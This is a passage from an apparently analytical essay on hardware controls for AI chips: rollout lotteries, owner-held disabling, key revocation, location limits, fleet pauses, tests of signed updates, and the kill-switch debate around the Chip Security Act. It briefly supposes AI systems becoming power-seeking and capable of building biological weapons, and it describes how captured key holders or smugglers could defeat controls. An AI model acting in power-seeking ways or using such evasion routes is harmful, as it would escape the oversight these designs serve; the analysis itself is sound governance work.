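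If an update is released gradually, whoever chooses which machines get it first can target an owner. Key holders could test every risky update on the chips of Alder, the largest invented company in the earlier examples, or impose a new restriction on Alder a month before imposing it on competitors.

A public lottery could remove that choice. The key holders would first enter the update in the public log. After that, a randomness beacon would publish an unpredictable number. Several organisations, including Cloudflare, already run such a beacon together, called drand, which is designed so that no small group of them can predict or choose its output. Each chip would combine that number with the update and the permanent ID of the server it sits in:

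```
early = hash(beacon number, update, server ID) < 1% of the maximum
```

The hash behaves like a random number, so each server has a 1% chance of going first. Anyone who knows the server's ID can repeat the calculation. The beacon number must come after the log entry because otherwise key holders could keep making trivial changes to the file until the hash selected a rival's servers.

The draw uses an ID, so it should happen in the fixed acceptance check, and the rules should have no access to the ID or the result. The check should also limit the early stage to, for example, two weeks, after which the update would have to apply to everyone or lapse. Otherwise key holders could leave a restriction on the selected servers indefinitely.

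Selecting whole servers at random causes less disruption than selecting single chips. If each server holds eight chips, selecting 1% of chips individually would affect 7.7% of servers. Even if 1% of whole servers were selected instead, a training run on 1,000 chips would have about a 72% chance of including at least one selected server. Owners would therefore need a few days' notice to move those servers to smaller jobs.

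With 400,000 chips in 50,000 servers, Alder could expect about 500 servers to get an update first, and the number would almost always be between 430 and 570. A university with two servers would have a 1 in 10,000 chance that both got it first. Key holders could keep reissuing an update until both did, but they would need about 10,000 attempts on average, and each attempt would appear in the public log.

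Key holders may not have time to run a trial of an urgent security patch. They could send it to every chip at once without targeting anyone, but they would be taking the same risk Cloudflare took.

### Disabling at the owner's request

Owners could be given the power to shut down their own chips. A chip would store its owner's public key when first switched on, and would need regular signed permission from the owner to keep running. Only the owner's private key could renew that permission, transfer the chip to a buyer or turn off this requirement.

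If thieves took a shipment from a lorry, the owner would stop renewing the permission and the chips would soon be useless. Owner renewal would do much less against smuggling, because the registered owner is often part of the scheme. In the Supermicro case, the alleged front company would have been the owner and could have kept renewing.

A captured key holder could not misuse this feature if only the current owner could change the key stored in the chip. If the chip instead looked up its owner in an official registry, whoever ran the registry could record a friend as the owner of Alder's chips and let the friend disable them.

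Some owners will lose their private keys, and an authority able to reset those keys could also take over chips. Owners could instead appoint their own backups, such as three people, any two of whom could sign. A manufacturer or lender might insist on keeping the owner's key as a condition of sale, which would bring back discretionary enforcement through the contract, though buyers could at least see that condition before they paid. A government could still order an owner within its reach to stop renewing, but it would have to act openly against that owner.

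### Revoking a key only on proof that it has leaked

A chip could refuse to trust another chip's key only when someone publishes proof that the key has leaked. Intel's EPID (Enhanced Privacy ID), an anonymous attestation system, has a method that would work for this.

Under EPID, many chips share one public key, but each has its own secret number, f. Every signature a chip makes includes a random number B and a value K, which is the remainder when Bᶠ is divided by a large public prime. The signature also proves that f belongs to a genuine chip without revealing f.

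As a toy example, suppose the prime is 23 and the chip's secret is 7. If B is 2, then 2⁷ = 128, and K is the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 13. Next time B might be 4, which gives 4⁷ = 16,384 and a remainder of 8. With realistically large numbers, nobody could tell that both signatures came from the same chip. But if someone extracts the secret and publishes it, anyone can calculate 2⁷, get the same remainder of 13 and recognise the signature. A chip whose secret is 5 would have produced 9, so revoking the number 7 doesn't affect it.

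The published secret is itself proof of the leak, so chips can check it without a signature from a key holder. Once other chips had the leaked secret, they would refuse to share encrypted models or join clusters with any device that used it. The original chip could still work alone, which would limit the harm from a false revocation.

The main weakness is that a careful thief would never publish the secret. If every chip numbered its attestations, it might still be possible to detect some unpublished copies, because two different statements signed by one key with the same number would show that two devices were using that key. But this would catch only copies whose numbering clashed with the original's, and linking the statements would reduce anonymity.

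EPID's second method revokes the key that made a particular signature, without anyone needing to know the secret. Every other chip then has to prove that it didn't make that signature. This could stop a thief who kept the secret hidden, but it requires no proof of a leak, so a captured key holder could take a signature from one of Alder's chips and revoke that chip. A design meant to prevent targeting should leave this method out.

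If the factory generated the chips' secrets, it could also abuse proof-based revocation by keeping copies and publishing the ones for Alder's chips. Each chip should therefore generate its own secret internally, and auditors should confirm that the circuit never reveals it.

### Location limits that ignore which chip is asking

A location limit can use the anonymous signals described earlier to restrict where chips run without identifying them. For example, the limit might allow every chip to run only within 1,000 kilometres of an approved landmark server.

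Such a limit would recover some control over smuggling. Beijing is more than 4,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from a Malaysian landmark would take at least 40 milliseconds, and a limit of 10 milliseconds would stop a chip in Beijing from running. The same limit would apply to other routes, such as the direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions that C4ADS (2026) describes.

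A distance limit doesn't match national borders precisely. Seoul is about 950 kilometres from Beijing, so a landmark in Seoul could in principle let a smuggled chip run in Beijing. A shorter limit would fix this but require more landmarks to cover the same territory.

A limit that ignores identity also can't let legal chips work in a country while blocking smuggled ones. If the United States licensed some sales to China and set up landmarks for those chips, smuggled chips nearby could use the same landmarks. The limit also wouldn't affect Chinese customers who rent chips abroad, a practice that Epoch AI says American rules generally allow.

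The same mechanism could reflect differences in national law. A ruleset identical on every chip might set a lower training cap inside the EU than outside it. But in a country with only one large developer, a national rule would target that developer.

Captured key holders could withdraw the landmarks around one company's data centre. To prevent this, the acceptance check could require each region to be large and let updates add landmarks but never remove them. But then nobody could remove a landmark whose keys had been stolen. Requiring replies from two landmarks run by different states would reduce the danger from such a landmark, though it would also give each state more chances to shut a region down.

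### A short pause for every chip

Key holders might also need to stop the whole fleet in an emergency, for example if someone published a way to bypass the training cap. Like other off-switches, the pause would have to work by withholding permission. Every chip could need a new broadcast licence each day, so that all the chips would stop if the key holders stopped issuing licences. After seven days, the fixed acceptance check would let the chips run again under the last ruleset, without any signature.

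The check would also guarantee 90 days of running between pauses, so that key holders could not impose one pause after another. The chips could then be stopped for at most 7 days in every 97, or about 7% of the time. They would need a reliable clock that kept running during a pause, because owners would have a strong incentive to make it run fast.

A week might be long enough to write and distribute a patch, but is probably too short to negotiate new rules. Daily licences would also be too slow for an AI catastrophe that unfolded in minutes, which is why Dalrymple wanted updates every ten minutes.

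Like any general shutdown, a pause would cost some owners more than others. In the earlier three-state example, a week's pause would cost $336 million in total, and state A would bear 60% of that. Key holders could also time a pause to delay a rival's product launch, and any government chips outside the fleet would keep working.

Requiring broad agreement would make such abuse harder. If a pause required six of seven key holders, any two could prevent it by signing the day's licence. A baseline ruleset could keep small clusters running during a pause, so a hospital would not lose a diagnostic system because of a flaw in the rules for large training runs.

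If the danger lasted longer than a week, governments would have to order data centres to stay off. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could power down or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would also stop ordinary AI services, but it would not require anyone to hold a permanent off-switch.

### What courts, inspectors and export controls can do

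Governments can already act against one company without touching its chips. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne Data Centers dropped Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, after the United States put it on a trade blacklist. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But a blacklist mainly cuts off future supplies and services, and it doesn't disable chips that a company has already hidden.

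Inspections have had mixed results. A $120 million order on Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia's staff. The March indictment alleges that smugglers set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Guarantee processors would make that trick much harder. An inspector could ask each device to sign a random number, which a dummy server couldn't do without a genuine key. Aarne and Petrie also suggest tamper-resistant cameras, and logs that would require owners to explain why a chip had been switched off. Uniform rules allow all of this, because an attestation can identify a chip without restricting what it computes.

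Courts can order a cloud company to close a customer's account, and police can seize machines or cut off their power. These methods work much better at home than abroad. No narrow exception covers an owner who misuses chips without breaking a technical rule and is beyond the reach of a friendly court. Nor does any cover a state that needs to prove it has disabled its lost chips. The table marks these and the other needs that only a targeted power could meet on the chip itself.

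| Need | Narrow exception | Targeted power needed? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop stolen chips | Owner stops renewing permission | No | Police |
| Stop chips smuggled into a region with no legal chips | Location limit for all chips | No | Customs checks, trade blacklists |
| Stop smuggled chips where legal ones also run | None | **Yes** | Inspections with signed challenges, prosecutions |
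| Prove that lost chips are disabled | None | **Yes** | Random inspections, cameras, power logs |
| Stop one owner's hidden misuse | None | **Yes** | Courts, seizure, closing cloud accounts |
| Reject a key after a published leak | Revocation on proof | No | Replacing the chip |
| Reject a key on suspicion of a secret leak | None, unless its signatures conflict | **Yes** | Physical inspection of the chip |
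| Apply different national laws | Regional rules, if each region has many owners | No | National courts and regulators |
| Catch a faulty update early | Lottery for the first servers | No | Testing before release |
| Stop the fleet in an emergency | Pause that ends automatically | No | Government shutdown orders with inspections |

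## Testing a design and deciding whether it is worth having

To find out whether key holders could use a rule update to target one owner, an assessor should try to do it with updates that every key holder has signed. If a hostile update fails only because a signature is missing, the assessor hasn't learned whether the chip would block it if all the key holders had signed.

Suppose the chip combines the main protections described so far. Its fixed acceptance check reads updates in a small rule language that can limit only the operations in a training run and the number of linked chips. The counting code is fixed as well. At the start of the test, the settings are:

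- Five of seven key holders must sign an ordinary update.
- The training cap is 10²⁷ operations. Updates can move it between a floor of 10²⁶ and a maximum of 10²⁸.
- The cluster cap is 1 million chips, with a floor of 100,000.
- Every update must appear in a public log whose root has signatures from seven of ten witnesses.
- Every new restriction needs an independent reviewer's certificate showing how widely the burden falls. If it falls mainly on one owner, all seven key holders must sign and the notice period is longer.
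- Each update has an expiry date, which any one key holder can extend through the log.
- Clusters of up to 16 chips always run.

Nobody has built such a chip, so the results below come from applying its rules by hand. To test a real one, the assessor would need a few chips made with the same masks as the rest but loaded with test keys. The key holders should not sign hostile files with their real keys, because if a signed file leaked, a chip with a faulty check might install it. The assessor should also confirm that no chip on sale accepts the test keys.

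### Eight signed updates

| Update | Result | What decides | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the speed of every chip on a list of serial numbers | Rejected | The rule language has no term for a serial number | Whether rules can learn a chip's identity in some other way |
| Lower the training cap to 10²⁶, in a file sent only to Alder | Rejected | The file has no proof that it is in the public log | Whether the witnesses are independent |
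| Raise the training cap to 10²⁸ for every chip | Accepted | The new cap does not exceed the maximum | Whether larger training runs are safe |
| Lower the training cap to 10²⁶ for every chip | Accepted | The new cap is not below the floor | Whether the danger justifies the loss |
| Limit every cluster to 200,000 chips | Accepted after longer notice | The certificate shows one affected owner, and all seven key holders have signed | Whether the limit has a real safety purpose |
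| Patch a bug in the counting code | Rejected | An update has no field for code | Whether to adjust the cap or replace the chips |
| Install a new acceptance check | Rejected | An update has no field for code | Whether the check on the chip matches the published one |
| Replace all seven key holders | Accepted | The new list is long enough for the number of signatures required | Who controls the new keys |

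A chip with a loosen-only rule would also reject the lower training cap and the cluster limit. It would treat the other six files the same way.

Reviewers need to read the whole file that raises the training cap, because it contains other numbers too. If the file also raises the floor to 10²⁸, no later update can bring the cap back down.

As in the earlier example, the cluster limit affects only Alder, the largest of the five invented companies. It still looks regular, because it uses a round number above the floor and no small cluster faces a stricter rule than a larger one. The chip cannot distinguish a limit set because Alder's cluster is dangerous from one set because the key holders dislike Alder. If the reviewer falsely certified that the limit had a broad effect, five signatures would be enough to approve it.

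Rejecting the patch has a drawback. Suppose the patch would fix the bug described earlier, which lets a developer train with twice the cap by splitting a run between two clusters. The key holders can't repair the code, but they can lower the cap to 5 × 10²⁶. Anyone using the trick would then be limited to the original 10²⁷, but honest developers would lose half their allowance. A more complex chip with a built-in proof checker could accept the patch.

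Of the eight files, the one that replaces the key holders could do the most lasting damage, although it looks like routine administration. A hostile group that got hold of five keys for one day could sign an update that lowers the training cap to the floor of 10²⁶ operations and replaces all seven public keys with its own. Even if the rightful key holders recovered their keys by the next morning, no chip would accept them. The group still couldn't single out an owner or go below the floor, but it could hold every chip there for as long as it liked.

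Designers could close most of this gap by having the fixed check delay any change of key holders by 90 days and let any three current holders cancel it. Three of the seven holders can already block an ordinary update by not signing, so this adds little to their power. But a thief with three stolen keys could cancel the update meant to replace them.

Some files are harmful only when installed in sequence, for example if one update removes a limit and the next violates it. The assessor should therefore install the accepted files in several orders and retry the rejected ones each time.

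### Sending nothing

The assessor also has to test what happens when no update file arrives. The key holders should send nothing to one test cluster, which stands in for Alder's, while the others get their updates. Before the old rules expire, the assessor copies the new file from another cluster and installs it on the stand-in. If the copy works, key holders can't cut Alder off without cutting off everyone. If it fails, the chip depends on something made for it alone, and whoever makes that can shut Alder down, regardless of how the acceptance check treats updates.

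In a second trial, no cluster receives the file. Any one of the seven key holders should be able to extend the old rules. If none does, clusters of up to 16 chips should keep running, and larger ones should all stop on the same date, whoever owns them.

### Verification without enforcement

A government worried about the abuse of an off-switch could also choose not to build one. Chips would report facts about themselves, and people would decide how to respond. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for a bill discussed below, describes a simple version called ping-based location verification, which uses timed signals to estimate a chip's location to within about 50 miles. Companies could add this to existing chips with a software update, and a chip that turned up in the wrong country would keep working.

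Nvidia already has a related product, a free monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

Reports can still harm an owner. A captured authority could pretend that honest reports were false, or use location data to plan a seizure. But it would need other people to act on its claims, and the owner's chips would keep running in the meantime.

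The table compares this arrangement with three that do enforce rules. It covers loosen-only chips with no expiry date and individual licences from a single authority, which may need several signatures to issue one.

| Problem | Verification without enforcement | Uniform rules that can tighten | Uniform loosen-only rules | Individual licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One captured key holder | Can misuse reports but not stop chips | Can't change the rules alone | Can't change the rules alone | Can cut off any owner if one signature is enough, or if every signature is needed |
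| Captured signers acting together | Can misuse reports but not stop chips | Can tighten everyone's rules to the floor, or let them expire | Can only loosen, but permanently | Can cut off any owner |
| Missing chips | Stop reporting but keep running | Keep running under the current cap | Keep running under the cap they already had | Stop when the licence runs out, if the authority knows they are missing |
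| Newly found danger | People have to intervene at each site | Key holders can lower the cap as far as the floor | Only new chips can be stricter | The authority can stop chips within one licence period |
| Software flaw | Reports may be wrong, but chips keep running | Fixed code stays faulty, though a lower cap may compensate | A loophole stays open on every chip already sold | The next licence can require a patch, but a faulty licence check can stop honest owners' chips |

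Individual licences handle missing chips and new dangers best, and capture worst.

The best argument for uniform rules that can tighten is that they have no disastrous entry in the table. How well they work depends heavily on where the designers put the floor. If researchers discovered that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could do serious harm, a floor of 10²⁶ would protect that model's developers from tighter rules, along with everybody else below the floor.

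### The case against any kill switch

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects every arrangement in which someone else can disable a customer's chip. The company writes that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It argues that a kill switch would deliberately add a flaw, whereas governments and industry hurried to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws after researchers found them in computer processors. It also notes that researchers found serious weaknesses in the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages.

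Nvidia's objection about hackers applies most strongly to individual licences, because a thief who stole the licensing keys could switch off any owner or license everybody. Uniform rules and a floor would make stolen keys less useful to a thief. But Nvidia also objects to "a permanent flaw beyond user control", and that fairly describes an unpatchable bug in an acceptance check. A limit on targeting would not satisfy Nvidia, since the owner would still not control the rules.

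The company accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user". Its new policy on Fleet Intelligence goes beyond that principle, because neoclouds outside the United States must now use the tool.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, worries more about who could shut the chips down. RAND and another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, had proposed operating licences to strengthen export controls. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro replies that customers at home and abroad would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government, and that the added cost would make American chips less competitive. American officials had themselves warned that China could remotely disable cars on US roads and cranes in US ports. Castro argues that they would be outraged if other countries demanded the same power over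 products used in America.

A limit on targeting partly addresses this. A foreign buyer has less to fear from a rule that would hurt American companies just as much, but only if those companies use the same chips under the same rules. The cost would remain, and so would the suspicion, because a buyer in India would have to trust an audit of chips designed in California.

RAND had also proposed a second mechanism, "fixed set", which restricts a chip to communicating with approved chips or with no more than a certain number of others. Castro considers it much narrower than licensing and "significantly less controversial". The version with a maximum number resembles a uniform cluster cap that nobody can update, so even a firm opponent of kill switches may object less to a fixed rule than to a power that somebody can use at will.

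### The case for stronger control

The flexHEG paper proposes rules that are generally the same for everyone, with discretionary enforcement added where a chip can't detect misconduct. But that addition brings back the mechanism a captured key holder would use to target particular owners. Designers could confine it to some chips, such as those sold in regions where many go missing. Buyers of those chips would then bear all the risk of abuse and might well look for another supplier.

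James Petrie, who co-wrote the flexHEG reports, also wrote *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, so the two positions overlap. That paper concedes that physical control of data centres is the most straightforward way to govern AI chips. But commercial pressure and strategic interests often put chips in places with little oversight, where an off-switch would help most if the risks changed quickly. The paper gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of making biological weapons.

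Petrie's design tries to make a thief disable most of a chip's thousands of security blocks without damaging the circuits they control. This would reverse the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. Even 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of a chip like the H100. The main aim is to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more.

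The paper's security goals include preventing abuse of the blocks against legitimate users. It suggests that domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement could issue licences, but it leaves open how they should decide who gets one. The proposal therefore offers strong protection against owners who try to defeat the switch, but much less protection for owners who have done nothing wrong and don't receive a licence.

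*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* proposes slowing a chip by degrees rather than switching it off, partly to address AI systems that misbehave while working for honest users. In simulations of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, cutting one type of fast memory to an eighth of its normal size reduced the speed of processing a prompt by up to 80% but had almost no effect on the speed of generating the answer. Delaying access to the same memory slowed answer generation but had almost no effect on prompt processing.

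Gradual control would do less damage to other work on the same machines than a shutdown would, but it could also make targeting harder to notice. A company will complain the same day if its chips stop, but if they run 10% slower than its rivals', it may spend months looking for a fault in its own software.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is considering, would come close to verification without enforcement. It would direct the Commerce Department to require companies to keep track of advanced AI chips they ship abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the bill: inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips.

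According to the text that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quoted in 2025, the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That would cover the location limits described earlier. The group says the bill bans these mechanisms, but the quoted text only prevents the Commerce Department from using this law to demand a kill switch. A manufacturer could still build one, and a later Congress could still require one.

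The clause would also leave an existing power in place. Nvidia signs the firmware that its chips load at start-up, so a government could order Nvidia to sign a version that slows the chips. Owners could refuse to install that version, which would protect them as long as nothing forces them to update.

The Chip Security Act's timetable is slow. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a first tracking method. A study of stronger mechanisms can take two years, and the department then has up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until about four years after the bill becomes law. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without making them random, which gives smugglers time to prepare.

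In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that leaders of both chambers had already agreed. As of 4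 December, Congress had not yet released the final text of the defence bill, so the clause on kill switches could still change. The defence bill looks likely to pass, since Congress has approved one every year for more than half a century.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before Scott's committee on the day of the endorsement and acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in a written statement that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The admission strengthens the case for tracking more than the case for an off-switch, because nobody has yet seen how much smuggling a working tracking system would prevent.

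### The order to withdraw two AI models

A sceptic could object that these limits close off only one of the ways a government can hurt a company, and events in the United States in 2026 support the objection. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

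The government took Anthropic's best products off the market for 19 days without any special hardware. A limit built into chips would not have protected the company, because the government would have used the same order.

But the order depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company's staff had to take the models down, and it could have refused and gone to court, as Apple did in 2016. Chips without a licence stop without any action by the company, its cloud provider or a judge, so the company has nothing to refuse. They also stop in countries where American officials have no authority.

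Customers could also see that the models had gone, so the withdrawal was impossible to hide. A chip-level attack might look like a delay in issuing licences, or like a technical fault if the chips only slowed down.

Whether a chip-level power would also be faster depends on the design. A company needs time to read an order, take advice and carry it out. Chips that need new permission every ten minutes would stop before the company could do this, but a company whose chips have a 90-day licence might have weeks to respond.

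In one respect the order suited its purpose better than an off-switch would have, because it stopped only two of Anthropic's models. Disabling the chips Anthropic uses would have stopped all of them, and because Anthropic rents most of its computing power, it would also have hurt the chips' owners and perhaps other tenants. However, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that later versions of the off-switch could license only particular models. An authority with that power could withdraw one model from every chip in the world without asking its developer.

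The objection is therefore strong when a government acts openly against a company within its own borders, but much weaker when the action is secret or crosses borders. A limit on targeting would push a government back towards orders that a company can read, publicise and challenge.

### Deciding what to build

The sceptic's objection is also a reason to leave enforcement out of the chip altogether. Where inspectors and courts can reach the data centres that matter, verification without enforcement seems better. A captured key holder would have nothing to switch off, and governments could still act on what the chips report. Building an enforcement system and then limiting its abuse makes sense only if some dangerous training would otherwise happen beyond anyone's reach.

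If governments decide that such limits are worth having, the best starting point is uniform rules that can tighten as far as a fixed floor. These rules also work on smuggled chips, and key holders can respond to most new discoveries. A full loosen-only rule suits the rarer case in which governments begin with strict limits after an incident. Individual licences are worth their risks only to someone who fears unknown people having chips more than the wrong people controlling the licensing authority. A buyer in a country on bad terms with that authority will probably fear the authority more.

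Whichever enforcement system governments choose, either of two test results should be enough to reject a design that claims to prevent targeting: an update replaces the acceptance check, or a cluster stops because its owner did not receive something that no other owner could pass on.
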